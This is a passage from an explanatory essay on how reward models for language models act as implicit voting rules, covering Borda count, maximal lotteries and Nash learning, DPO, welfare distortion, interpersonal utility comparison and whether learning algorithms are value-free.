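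A realist might object that the network computes its answers in one particular way, whether or not researchers can determine which. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that a realist still needs evidence that singles out that way. This seems right, but the claim that most of the common questions lack a unique answer rests more on a record of failures than on proofs about each question. Identifiability depends on the question. For example, an experiment can determine whether removing a certain direction changes the network's answer to a certain prompt.

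A non-unique dictionary is still useful for questions of that kind. A researcher can use its features as guesses about what matters and then test them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends checking whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it affects anything else. A feature that passes can help to steer or monitor the model even if another seed would have produced a different one. But a dictionary may not be the best tool for the job. Jedryszek and Crook cite a large study in which classifiers built on dictionary features had no consistent advantage over those built on the raw activations.

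A reader can tell roughly what time the network represents from either dictionary of the clock, so the ambiguity is harmless for that use. It matters when a conclusion depends on having a complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that listing all of a model's features could show that it will never lie. But the network may still represent deception even if a dictionary contains no feature for it, since training with another seed or a larger dictionary might have produced one.

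## Which voting rule does a reward model apply to people who disagree?

Training a reward model on many people's comparisons involves hidden choices: which loss to use, whether to pool everyone's answers as if one person had given them, and which pairs to show people. Together, these choices amount to a voting rule. They differ from the choices behind two equally good dictionaries because, for a given prompt, set of responses and pool of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry loss has one optimum, up to a constant added to every score. There are no equally good solutions for a seed or a penalty to select between. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that many machine learning systems apply voting rules implicitly, often without explicit scrutiny of the values they contain.

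The optimum is unique unless some group of responses wins every comparison against the rest. In that case, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the group's scores and the others' widens, so training needs a penalty on large scores. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) reports a unique optimum for 1,320 of the 1,399 prompts in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which an average of about 17 people ranked four responses to each prompt.

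### Why the scores follow Borda count

Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer response y to response z. The voting rule called Borda count scores y by the average of P(y ≻ z) over randomly drawn alternatives z. With unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give each response any score ranks responses exactly by Borda count.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. The loss is the average of −P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over pairs, where σ is the logistic curve. Raising r(y) slightly changes the loss in proportion to the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z) over z. At the optimum this average is zero, so

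Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher score.

The equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to human feedback in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The proof doesn't assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If they do, the scores also reproduce every preference rate. Otherwise, the ranking still follows Borda count, but the reward model can be wrong about which of two responses most people prefer.

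Real training differs from this ideal case. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates and theorists often assume every voter ranks all of them. A reward model's raters each see only a few of the unlimited possible responses, and they may not resemble the people who will use the system. The model must also score responses that nobody rated. The theorem describes the rule that perfectly minimizing the loss would produce, and a particular network may follow that rule only roughly.

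### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Borda count adds up the votes each color gets when compared with each of the others. Red beats green 5–0 and loses to blue 2–3, for a total of 7 votes. Blue beats both red and green 3–2, for a total of 6, and green gets 2. Borda count therefore puts red first, although three of the five people put blue first.

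Solving the equation above for these votes gives red a score 0.31 higher than blue's and 1.55 higher than green's. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. More votes in the same proportions would not correct the error, because one score per colour cannot reproduce all three preference rates.

Training a language model on these scores magnifies the gap. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a reference model that treats the colours equally, the best policy gives red 21 times the probability of blue. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, split the KL penalty into two parts, one that rewards varied output and one that keeps the output likely under the reference model. For two responses, a suitable setting makes the policy match the population's split, adjusted for the reference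 model. In the colour example, the same setting narrows the gap but keeps red first, with 51% for red, 38% for blue and 11% for green.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed the prediction by training a small Gemma model on 2,048 simulated comparisons from such a population. After standard training with a reward model, it answered "red" almost every time. When they left green out of the data, it answered "blue", even though nobody had green as a first choice or had changed their mind about red and blue.

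There is still a reasonable case for red, because it is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people in five. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. That may be a better goal than pleasing a narrow majority when an assistant gives everyone the same answer. The standard objection is that Borda count can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Comparisons also record only which response someone prefers, not how strongly, so "acceptable" here means winning many comparisons.

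Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the three people who prefer blue pretended to like green more than red, red would drop to 4 wins and blue would lead with 6. The two who prefer red may already have misreported their own preferences. If they had ranked blue second and green last, blue would have had 8 wins to red's 7. Dai and Fleisig consider this less of a concern for reward models, because there are so many possible responses and each gets a score instead of one being chosen as the winner. Their view seems right for a rater who sees random pairs, but less so for a group that coordinates on one subject.

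### Steps that change the winner

As with identity preference optimization, the winner depends on how often each response appears among the candidates. Red leads if green makes up more than 20% of them, and blue leads if green makes up less.

Near-copies also change these shares. Language models often word one answer in many ways, so the number of candidates with that answer partly reflects how the model writes. If the candidates are four wordings of blue and one each of red and green, green's share drops to one sixth and blue leads. Only green's share matters here, so adding copies of red instead, for four wordings in total, would also make red lose to blue.

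*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-copies in this way and proposes a remedy. The method represents responses as points in a space and weights each one by the share of the space closer to it than to any other candidate. The loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses. Several wordings of blue then divide one region between them, and adding another hardly changes the scores, provided people's preferences vary smoothly across the space.

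The result now depends on how the engineer measures similarity. If the three colours have regions of equal size, red leads again. If the measure puts red and green close together in a corner, with 15% of the space each, blue leads. Halpern and colleagues note that the method replaces the problem of finding duplicates with the problem of specifying when responses count as close.

Another common step is to replace each split vote with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments do this on purpose, treating the minority's answers as noise. If all pairs are equally common, the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Blue wins two, red one and green none. Since blue beats both of the others, it stays first however often green appears. The rule gives the same weight to red's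 5–0 win over green as to blue's 3–2 win over red. Because blue never loses, the loss has no finite optimum. A penalty or a stopping point therefore has to set the size of the gaps between rewards.

The table gives each colour's average chance of winning, counting a draw against the same colour as half a win.

| Procedure | Red | Blue | Green | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All votes, colours equally common | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.30 | Red |
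| Green only 10% of candidates, the rest split equally | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.23 | Blue |
| Four wordings of blue | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 | Blue |
| Four wordings of blue, weighted, equal regions | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.30 | Red |
| Four wordings of blue, weighted, red and green 15% each | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.36 | Blue |
| Majority labels, colours equally common | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 | Blue |

A developer can also choose the voting rule deliberately by changing the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs losses whose optima match several classical voting rules.

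### Pooling answers to different questions

People can also give conflicting answers because they were asked different questions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, half of the labels record which response is more helpful and half record which is more harmless. A reward model trained on all of them isn't given the question as an input, so training combines the labels as if two groups of voters had disagreed about a single question. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context.

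Their 2023 method, distributional preference learning, was an early attempt to detect it. Instead of one score per response, the model predicts a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean and a spread, with the same formula as the Gaussian reward model described earlier, and another predicts probabilities for a fixed set of score levels. To measure hidden context, they compute

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average predicted variance).

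An r² near 1 means that the text of a response accounts for almost all the variation in its score. The first version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The second had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions r² was lowest for the mixture, although the model's input did not indicate that there were two kinds of label.

The drop in r² is more meaningful than the value itself. Like the Gaussian model's spreads, r² partly reflects the network's inductive bias, and the two versions gave quite different values for the same labels. A low r² also doesn't identify the missing information.

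Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Ranking answers by a very low quantile of the predicted distribution reduced this to 20% in the first version and 13% in the second, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This works because harmful but helpful answers have a wide distribution, and the low quantile penalizes width. Ranking by a low quantile is also a new aggregation rule, which gives more influence to whichever standard a response scores lower on.

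### Overruling a unanimous vote

An unrestricted reward model at least satisfies unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one response to another, it gives the first a higher score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) showed that this can fail when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, such as the internal activations of a pretrained network. With the Bradley-Terry loss and many similar ones, the best-fitting reward of this kind can rank two responses in the opposite order to the one everyone prefers.

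*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why with one person and three responses. Suppose the person's true reward is half the first feature plus the second, and the responses have features a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). Their true rewards are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the person prefers a to c and c to b. If the fitted model is a weighted sum of the features whose squared weights must add up to 1, the best weights are about (1.00, 0.06). These give c a reward of −0.09, so the model ranks b above c.

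Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the other responses mainly in the first feature, so the loss falls most if the model puts its limited weight on that feature. The difference between b and c is small, so ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss. Without the limit, the weights could grow until all three comparisons were right. When several people disagree, no explicit limit is necessary, because a large reward gap on a disputed comparison produces a high loss on the labels that contradict the model's ranking, and this also limits the weights.

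More flexible rewards don't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and a suitable limit on their weights. Their examples need only three voters, but the number of responses grows as the reward becomes more flexible, so a flexible enough model could still fit any one of these datasets correctly. The proofs don't show how often such failures occur in practice.

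Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the failure to respect unanimity matters even though large groups of raters rarely agree completely, because the "voters" can also be a few written principles. A response could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward. They show that, under suitable assumptions, a reward that is a weighted sum of features does respect unanimity if the differences between compared responses are spread evenly across all directions of the feature space and are equal in size. Even then, the reward can fail to reproduce a consistent majority ranking. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, training on majority labels recovers the majority ranking whenever a weighted sum can express it, but no weighted-sum rule that uses only majority outcomes always respects unanimity.

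### More features and more cycles

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that richer features, which might seem an obvious remedy for the problems of a restricted reward, can also reveal disagreements that no set of scores can represent. Suppose two thirds of people prefer response 1 to response 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Such a cycle can arise even if each person has a consistent ranking.

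A model whose features don't distinguish 1 from 3 must give them equal scores, so it predicts a 50% preference between them. This prediction is wrong because the features are too coarse. A model that can distinguish all three can give them any scores, but matching each two-thirds majority requires a gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but the differences between any three scores add up to zero. The best fit gives all three the same score.

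Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's excess loss is the sum of two such parts, one from the information that the features discard and one from the inconsistency that remains among the preferences the features capture. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and simulated data, the first part shrank and the second grew as they added features. The total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

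The second part can grow without richer features making a reward model worse. In the three-response example, both models score every response equally and have the same total loss. More generally, if the new features only add to the old ones, a flexible model doesn't have to use them, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise. Where the total did rise in the experiments, the likely cause is how the rewards were fitted or restricted. The result shows that better features can't fix a method that requires a single ranking when the population doesn't have one.

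### Winning head-to-head instead

Maximal lotteries can handle cycles directly because they don't need a ranking. A lottery gives each response a probability, and a maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on average. We compare two lotteries by drawing one response from each and checking which one more people prefer. In the colour example, blue beats each of the others, so the maximal lottery always picks blue, whether or not green is an option. In the three-response cycle, it picks each response a third of the time.

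Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. It treats training as a game in which two policies each write a response, and the policy whose response people prefer wins. The goal is a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment, an algorithm of this kind learned to answer "blue". When preferences among three colours formed a cycle, it learned to give each colour about a third of the time, while standard training settled on one arbitrarily.

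These methods favour responses that win majority contests, but they have drawbacks of their own. The lottery gives blue all the probability, although two in five people like it least. Exact copies of a response don't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however slightly they differ from the original. This is partly because a trivial preference between two wordings counts in full if most people share it.

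Holliday and colleagues found that in Nash learning, moving a response up in one person's ranking can make the model less likely to give it. For one CoVal prompt, using a Qwen model's probabilities as the reference, such a change lowered a response's probability from 59% to 45%. They prove that this can't happen with complete rankings if the KL penalty's strength, τ, is at least 1/8, but the original Nash learning experiments used 0.008. A τ that high also weakens the majority's influence. In the colour example with an even-handed reference model, blue gets over 99.99% of the probability when τ is 0.008 and about 59% when it is 1/8.

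The result of Nash learning can also depend on the order of the data. Holliday and colleagues split the rankings for another prompt into two batches and applied Nash learning to one after the other. One order put nearly all the probability on one response, and the reverse order put it on a different one. At τ = 0.01, at least 18% of the prompts had some split for which the order made a noticeable difference. DPO avoids both flaws. Each batch multiplies a response's probability by a factor that doesn't depend on the other batch, so the order of the batches makes no difference.

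With complete rankings and an even-handed reference model, DPO puts responses in the same order as Borda count but spaces their probabilities differently. Unlike in the standard probabilistic version of Borda, adding a voter who ranks a response first can make that response less likely in DPO, because the new ranking also changes the fitted scores of the other responses. For one CoVal prompt, adding such a voter cut the response's probability from 87% to 27%. The reference model in that case, a version of Mistral, had given nearly all its probability to a single response. With an even-handed reference, Holliday and colleagues found only negligible effects of this kind on CoVal. When they trained models with DPO, nearly all the predicted reversals appeared.

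## What can pairwise comparisons not reveal about people's welfare?

A voting rule counts how many people prefer one response to another, but welfare also depends on how much better the response is for each person. Suppose each person has a utility for every response, which is a number that measures how good the response is for them. The welfare of a response is then the average of these utilities.

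If 60% of people prefer response y to response y′ and 40% prefer y′, y wins 60% of comparisons regardless of how strongly each person feels. When everyone gains one unit of welfare from getting their preferred response instead of the other, choosing y over y′ gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 more welfare per person on average. When the 40% care three times as much, the difference is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so y′ is better. Asking more people which response they prefer would not distinguish these two cases.

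Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning procedure can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even an unlimited number of them. They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of students each lose 1 unit of utility from the extra text and 20% each gain 20, mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2, even though 80% of students prefer the answer without it.

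A reward model does rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. The grant doesn't meet that condition because a few people gain a great deal from one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous in other settings.

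### Why noisy choices don't settle it

Under the Bradley-Terry model, many noisy answers from one person would reveal the size of the utility gap between two options, because the person would choose the higher-utility option 95% of the time if the gap were 3 and only 73% of the time if it were 1. But when many people answer once each, we can estimate only the average of their choice probabilities.

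In the 60/40 example with noisy choices, y wins 54.6% of comparisons if every gap is 1 and 45.8% if the minority's gap is 3, so noise makes those two populations distinguishable by their win rates. But other populations can still have the same win rate. If 60% prefer y by 2.26 and 40% prefer y′ by 5, y again wins 54.6% of comparisons, although choosing it now lowers welfare by 0.64 per person.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. Increasing the majority's gap from 1 to 2.26 makes them about 17 percentage points more likely to pick y. Increasing the minority's gap from 1 to 5 makes them only 26 points more likely to pick y′, although their gap grew about three times as much.

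The problem would not arise if the chance of picking y rose linearly with strength of preference. If that chance were 0.5 + 0.1 × gap, the win rate would be 0.5 + 0.1 × the average gap, and anyone could calculate the difference in welfare from it. The two tied populations would then have win rates of 52% and 43.6%.

Halpern and colleagues call a linear link the only exception, but Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, state the impossibility for any continuous link. The two statements may differ because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so a link can be linear only over a limited range of gaps. In this example the range ends at 5.

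### How much welfare can a method lose?

A method that can't identify the best response might still find a fairly good one. Distortion measures how badly the method can do, as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means that it may achieve only half of it.

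Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. A person with utilities u picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic curve and β, the same for everyone, is higher when people choose more consistently. The results depend on

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

D is the logistic curve's slope at a gap of zero divided by its average slope up to the largest possible gap, so it measures how far the curve is from a straight line. If people pick their least preferred response over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34.

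| Method, with unlimited data and no KL penalty | Distortion | At β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, if each person makes one comparison | At least D, with many responses | At least 2.34 |
| Maximal lotteries, the rule behind Nash learning | D | 2.34 |
| Borda count, the rule behind standard reward learning | More than D, at most D² | Between 2.34 and 5.5 |

For very consistent people, Borda's distortion is at least about β, or twice D.

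An example shows why no rule can do better than D. At β = 4.6, suppose about 19% of people get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from every other response, while the rest get 0 from response a and 0.1 from every other. The minority nearly always picks response a over another, the majority picks it 39% of the time, and every pair of responses splits 50:50. Response a has 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but the comparisons don't distinguish it from the others. When there are many responses, any rule will almost always fail to choose it.

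If each person makes two or more comparisons, the lower bound still holds for rules that rarely choose a response that loses to every other response by majority vote. Both rules in the table meet this condition. Gölz and colleagues note that a more complex rule could use patterns in each person's answers.

Nash learning keeps its guarantee when the policy may move only a limited distance from its reference model, but standard reward learning can do much worse under that limit. Suppose 95% of people give a utility of 0.2 to response a, 0 to b and 1 to c, while 5% give 1 to b and 0 to the others. At β = 4.6, a beats c 4.8% of the time and b beats c 5.9% of the time. If nearly all comparisons involve c, the reward model scores b above a, although a has almost four times b's average utility. This does no harm if the policy can choose c. But if the reference model almost never writes c, the policy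 has to choose between a and b, and training favors b. Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the loss in welfare can grow exponentially with β.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference model writes. It shows that when the two match, a version of the standard method with capped rewards has a distortion proportional to β, the best possible up to a constant factor. In the example, comparisons between the reference model's own responses would mostly set a against b, and a would win 68% of them. The standard method therefore looks much better than the exponential bound suggests, provided developers collect comparisons on responses like those the reference model writes.

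### How much does each person count?

These guarantees rest on assumptions about how to compare people. Either rule can be applied without knowing β, but calculating its distortion requires β. Using one β for everyone also treats more consistent choices as a sign of stronger preferences. If Ana picks her favourite more reliably than Ben picks his, the model treats Ana as having more at stake, though Ben may only be more distracted.

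A common and stronger convention rescales each person's utilities so that their worst response has utility 0 and their best has 1. Like the anchor action in inverse reinforcement learning, this is a normalization, but it also determines how much each person counts. If y and y′ are the only responses, everyone's gap becomes 1, so y wins in both of the original 60/40 populations and the minority's higher stakes no longer affect the result.

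Adding a third response, z, can reverse the result. Suppose the majority finds z terrible, so their stretched scale puts y at 1, y′ at 0.7 and z at 0. The minority's scale puts y′ at 1, z at 0.5 and y at 0. Choosing y over y′ now changes welfare by 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.22 per person, although nobody has changed their mind about y or y′.

Economists have argued for nearly a century about comparing one person's welfare with another's. Lionel Robbins held in 1932 that no observation can test whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that people make such comparisons all the time, by imagining themselves with someone else's circumstances and tastes. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that some conclusions need only rough comparisons. In the 60/40 example, y′ is better whenever the minority's stakes are more than 1.5 times the majority's, so someone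 who is sure that the ratio is between 2 and 4 can choose y′ without settling on an exact number.

Goals other than average utility also need a zero point for each person. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The average is the same for both. In a group of two, Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, is 4 for the first response and 3 for the second. If we add 2 to both utilities of the person who gets less from the second response, each person still prefers the same response as before, but the products become 8 and 9, so Nash welfare is now higher for the second response.

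Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards, plus a constant, ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the preference data. They recommend equal weights, since unequal ones would need a strong justification. But equal weights mean little until someone has decided what counts as one unit of reward for each person, and in their model the assumed noise formula sets that unit.

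### What richer answers add

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. The paper describes each response by a list of features and each person by a weight for every feature. A person's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its features, and the squares of each person's weights add up to 1.

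Suppose y is one unit more formal than y′ and the two are equally brief. The majority gives formality a weight of 0.3 and brevity a weight of 0.95. A lukewarm minority has weights of −0.3 and 0.95, and an intense one has weights of −0.9 and 0.44. With either minority, y wins 60% of comparisons, as before. If y is also half a unit briefer than y′, the lukewarm minority switches to y because −0.3 + 0.48 is positive, while the intense minority stays with y′ because −0.9 + 0.22 is negative. y then wins 100% of comparisons in the population with the lukewarm minority and still 60% in the other, so we can use this second comparison to tell how much the minority cares about formality.

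With enough questions of this kind, the answers determine the average weights. For any one person, averaging the directions of all the differences they would accept gives a vector that points along their own weights and has the same length for everyone. Averaging these vectors over people therefore gives the average weights times a known constant.

This result holds only if utilities are weighted sums of known features and developers can ask about every combination of features. It also depends on normalizing each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1. This normalization makes someone who cares deeply about everything count the same as someone who cares a little about everything. The method can therefore measure how much a person cares about formality relative to brevity, but the normalization determines how much that person counts relative to others.

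One comparison per person doesn't reveal how unequally people fare. If half the population has certain weights and the other half has the opposite weights, people split 50:50 on every question, whatever the weights are. Every response then has an average utility of zero, but some responses leave everyone indifferent while others please half the people and upset the rest.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights, because they show which answers the same person gives. One graded answer per person, recording whether their preference exceeds a fixed strength, is also enough for almost any choice of that strength. But developers must then control the size of the difference between the two responses as well as its direction. A developer who knew the full distribution could penalize unequal outcomes, or offer a set of responses so that most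 people find one they like.

Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of answers from the same person can be used to estimate how much people's gaps vary. They use this estimate to correct DPO, which brings it closer to the average reward but isn't guaranteed to reach it. Preference datasets often omit who gave which answer, so keeping an anonymous identifier for each person would be an easy improvement.

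In a more demanding design, one person of every type judges each pair of responses. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model and the types are equally common, the odds that a unanimous panel chooses y rather than y′ are e raised to the sum of the types' utility gaps, where each gap is the type's utility for y minus its utility for y′. Suppose there are five types and three prefer y by 1. If the other two prefer y′ by 1, the sum is 1 and about 73% of unanimous panels choose y. If they prefer y′ by 3, the sum is −3 and only about 5% of unanimous panels choose y.

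However, such panels would be unanimous only about 4% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this form that reliably finds the best policy must discard all answers that are not unanimous. They tested the method on a Llama model with three simulated types of user, who liked long, short or medium-length text. The method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. To build the dataset, they redrew the simulated answers until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

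Best-of-three questions, in which a person picks a favourite from three responses, can separate populations that pairwise questions can't. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses a, b, c from best to worst and the other half ranks them c, b, a. In a second population, half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b. Every pair splits 50:50 in both populations, but half of the second would pick b as their favourite and nobody in the first would. Halpern and colleagues report a 2026 result by Cherapanamjeri and others that such questions identify essentially everything in a model with hidden utilities, under suitable structural conditions. An and Du describe a related argument for three-way feedback when a population contains unobserved types.

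Response times may also help, because they can carry information about how strong a preference is, as Halpern and colleagues note. If people answer faster when more is at stake, quick votes from the 40% and slow ones from the 60% would be evidence that y′ is better. But that inference needs a model of how preference strength affects speed, and people also differ in how fast they read.

Some disagreement may not reflect opposed interests. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when a split vote reflects lasting differences between people and when it comes from forcing them to choose between two options. A 50:50 split could mean that two groups want opposite things, or that nobody cares and everyone guessed. Letting people answer "no preference" would help tell these cases apart.

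### When nobody disagrees

Comparisons can mislead even if they all come from one perfectly consistent person. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) treat questions to a language model as the voters and the model's strategies for answering them as the candidates. They assume that the model learned these strategies in its initial training, and that later training only teaches it when to use each one. Since the model can't tell all questions apart, it must sometimes use one strategy for a group of them.

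Suppose a model can answer a group of maths questions either quickly or with careful checking. On 60% of them, both answers are right and the quick one is better by one unit because it is shorter. On the other 40%, the quick answer is wrong and the careful one is better by three units. An evaluator who compares the answers prefers the quick one 60% of the time, but the careful one is better by 0.6 units on average. This is the earlier 60/40 example with questions in place of people.

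Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any method that learns only from comparisons, there is some goal for which the best achievable utility exceeds what the method achieves by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons collected during training. They argue that comparisons therefore tend to suppress robust habits such as backtracking, which often look unnecessary but sometimes prevent an error. Since the theorem concerns the worst goal for each method, it doesn't show how large the loss is on ordinary tasks.

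The problem would disappear if the model could recognize which questions need checking, because it could then use the better strategy on each. Developers could also tell evaluators not to penalize unnecessary checking, but only if the developers already know that checking is useful. Zhao and colleagues recommend collecting human scores as well. Scores are easier to collect here than in the original 60/40 example, because one evaluator can judge how much worse a wrong answer is than a long one without comparing different people's welfare.

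## Is choosing among equally good solutions a value judgement?

A convention for rescaling everyone's utilities also sets how much each person counts, so choosing one clearly involves a value judgement. Choosing a random seed doesn't seem to, but some philosophers argue that every learning algorithm depends on values, because data alone never determine which model to use.

### The argument from underdetermination

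Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), takes an argument from the philosophy of science. Any finite set of observations fits more than one hypothesis, so drawing a general conclusion requires assumptions that the observations don't supply. Johnson calls these assumptions "canons of inference", and they include the parameters and constraints of machine learning programs.

A defender of value-free science can accept this and reply that the assumptions should reflect only epistemic values, those that help people find the truth. Thomas Kuhn's well-known list of such values consists of accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Johnson answers that these values can't be cleanly separated from social and political ones. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg (2026) sets out two versions of this answer. The first is that people need a reason to prefer the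 values on the list, and that reason may be political. For example, if established theories ignored women, preferring new theories that agree with them continues the neglect, even though such agreement looks like a neutral virtue. The second is that a neutral-sounding value can have social content in a particular setting. For example, the developers of a sleeping drug treated men's metabolism as the standard case, which was simpler, and women ended up taking doses that were too high.

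*Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* (Dotan, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion from a "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose a model must approve or refuse ten new cases, and all 1,024 patterns of right answers are equally likely. Every model then gets five right on average, however well it fits the old cases. Dotan argues that accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer one theory over another without further assumptions, and that non-epistemic values are the natural basis for choosing.

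### Reasons that concern accuracy

Sterkenburg thinks these arguments are too hasty. The theorem Dotan uses treats all possible worlds as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned. Weaker versions still show that a learner needs assumptions, but these can be beliefs about the subject rather than value judgements. For example, the designers of a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits reused the same detectors across the whole image because they knew that a detector useful in one part is probably useful in others, and they expected the reuse to make the network more accurate.

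There can be a reason of this kind for preferring simplicity too. If a class of models is limited enough, the member with the lowest training error will probably be almost as accurate on new cases from the same source as the best member of the class. People can therefore prefer simplicity because it helps guarantee learning, without valuing it for its own sake. Sterkenburg accepts that such reasons don't answer the sceptic who asks why the future should resemble the past. But social values don't answer the sceptic either, so the lack of an ultimate justification doesn't show that they provide the missing one.

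Putting these reasons into practice requires further judgements. The designers of the digit reader wanted few misread digits, but gradient descent can't minimize a count of mistakes directly, so they minimized squared error. They also had to choose a range for the random starting weights. Evidence didn't determine either choice, and convenience influenced both. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience should be grouped with ethical and social values, but concludes that design always mixes epistemic and non-epistemic reasons.

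This reply doesn't address Johnson's separate argument about the consequences of errors. More mistakes are acceptable in a program that detects people to switch on an office light than in one that does so to steer a car, so deciding how much accuracy is enough requires a view about harm. Sterkenburg notes that philosophers generally consider this the strongest argument that values play a role.

### The two weights again

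In the two-weight model, suppose the first input measures how much an action benefits a user and the second how much it benefits a bystander, with negative numbers for harm. The training case is an action that gives the user 2 and the bystander 1, and people rate it 2. The new input (1, −3) is then an action that helps the user slightly and hurts the bystander badly. The model refuses this action with weights (0.8, 0.4), which give it a score of −0.4, but approves it with weights (1, 0), because the effect on the bystander then has zero weight.

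An engineer could cite the guarantee for limited classes to defend using one adjustable weight instead of two. But there are several ways to remove a weight, and they give different outputs on the new action. Fixing b at zero gives 1, fixing a at zero gives −6, and requiring the weights to be equal gives about −1.3. A guarantee based on the number of weights is the same for all three classes, and it doesn't extend to actions of a kind that the source never produces. The epistemic reason for simplicity therefore supports using a smaller class, but not leaving out the bystander.

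The example also shows a gap in the argument from underdetermination. Coordinate descent reaches (1, 0) if it adjusts the weight a first, and the engineer may have listed that weight first for no reason. In that case, the data didn't determine the outcome, but no value was a reason for it either. Sterkenburg distinguishes values that are reasons for a choice from values that the choice affects, and sets the latter aside because almost every choice affects something people value. But the effects matter more to someone deciding which choices to examine. Here, the order of the two variables matters only because it determines whether bystanders count.

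### Three kinds of choice

Choices can therefore be sorted by what depends on them and what evidence could support them.

| Kind of choice | Example | What would change its kind |
|---|---|---|
| Convention without consequence | Setting the free constant in one reward model's scores for a prompt | Taking the lowest score across several reward models, because the constants can then change which response wins |
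| Choice with an epistemic defence | Using the base model whose reward model best predicts new human comparisons | Finding two base models that predict equally well but rank "freedom" and "love" differently |
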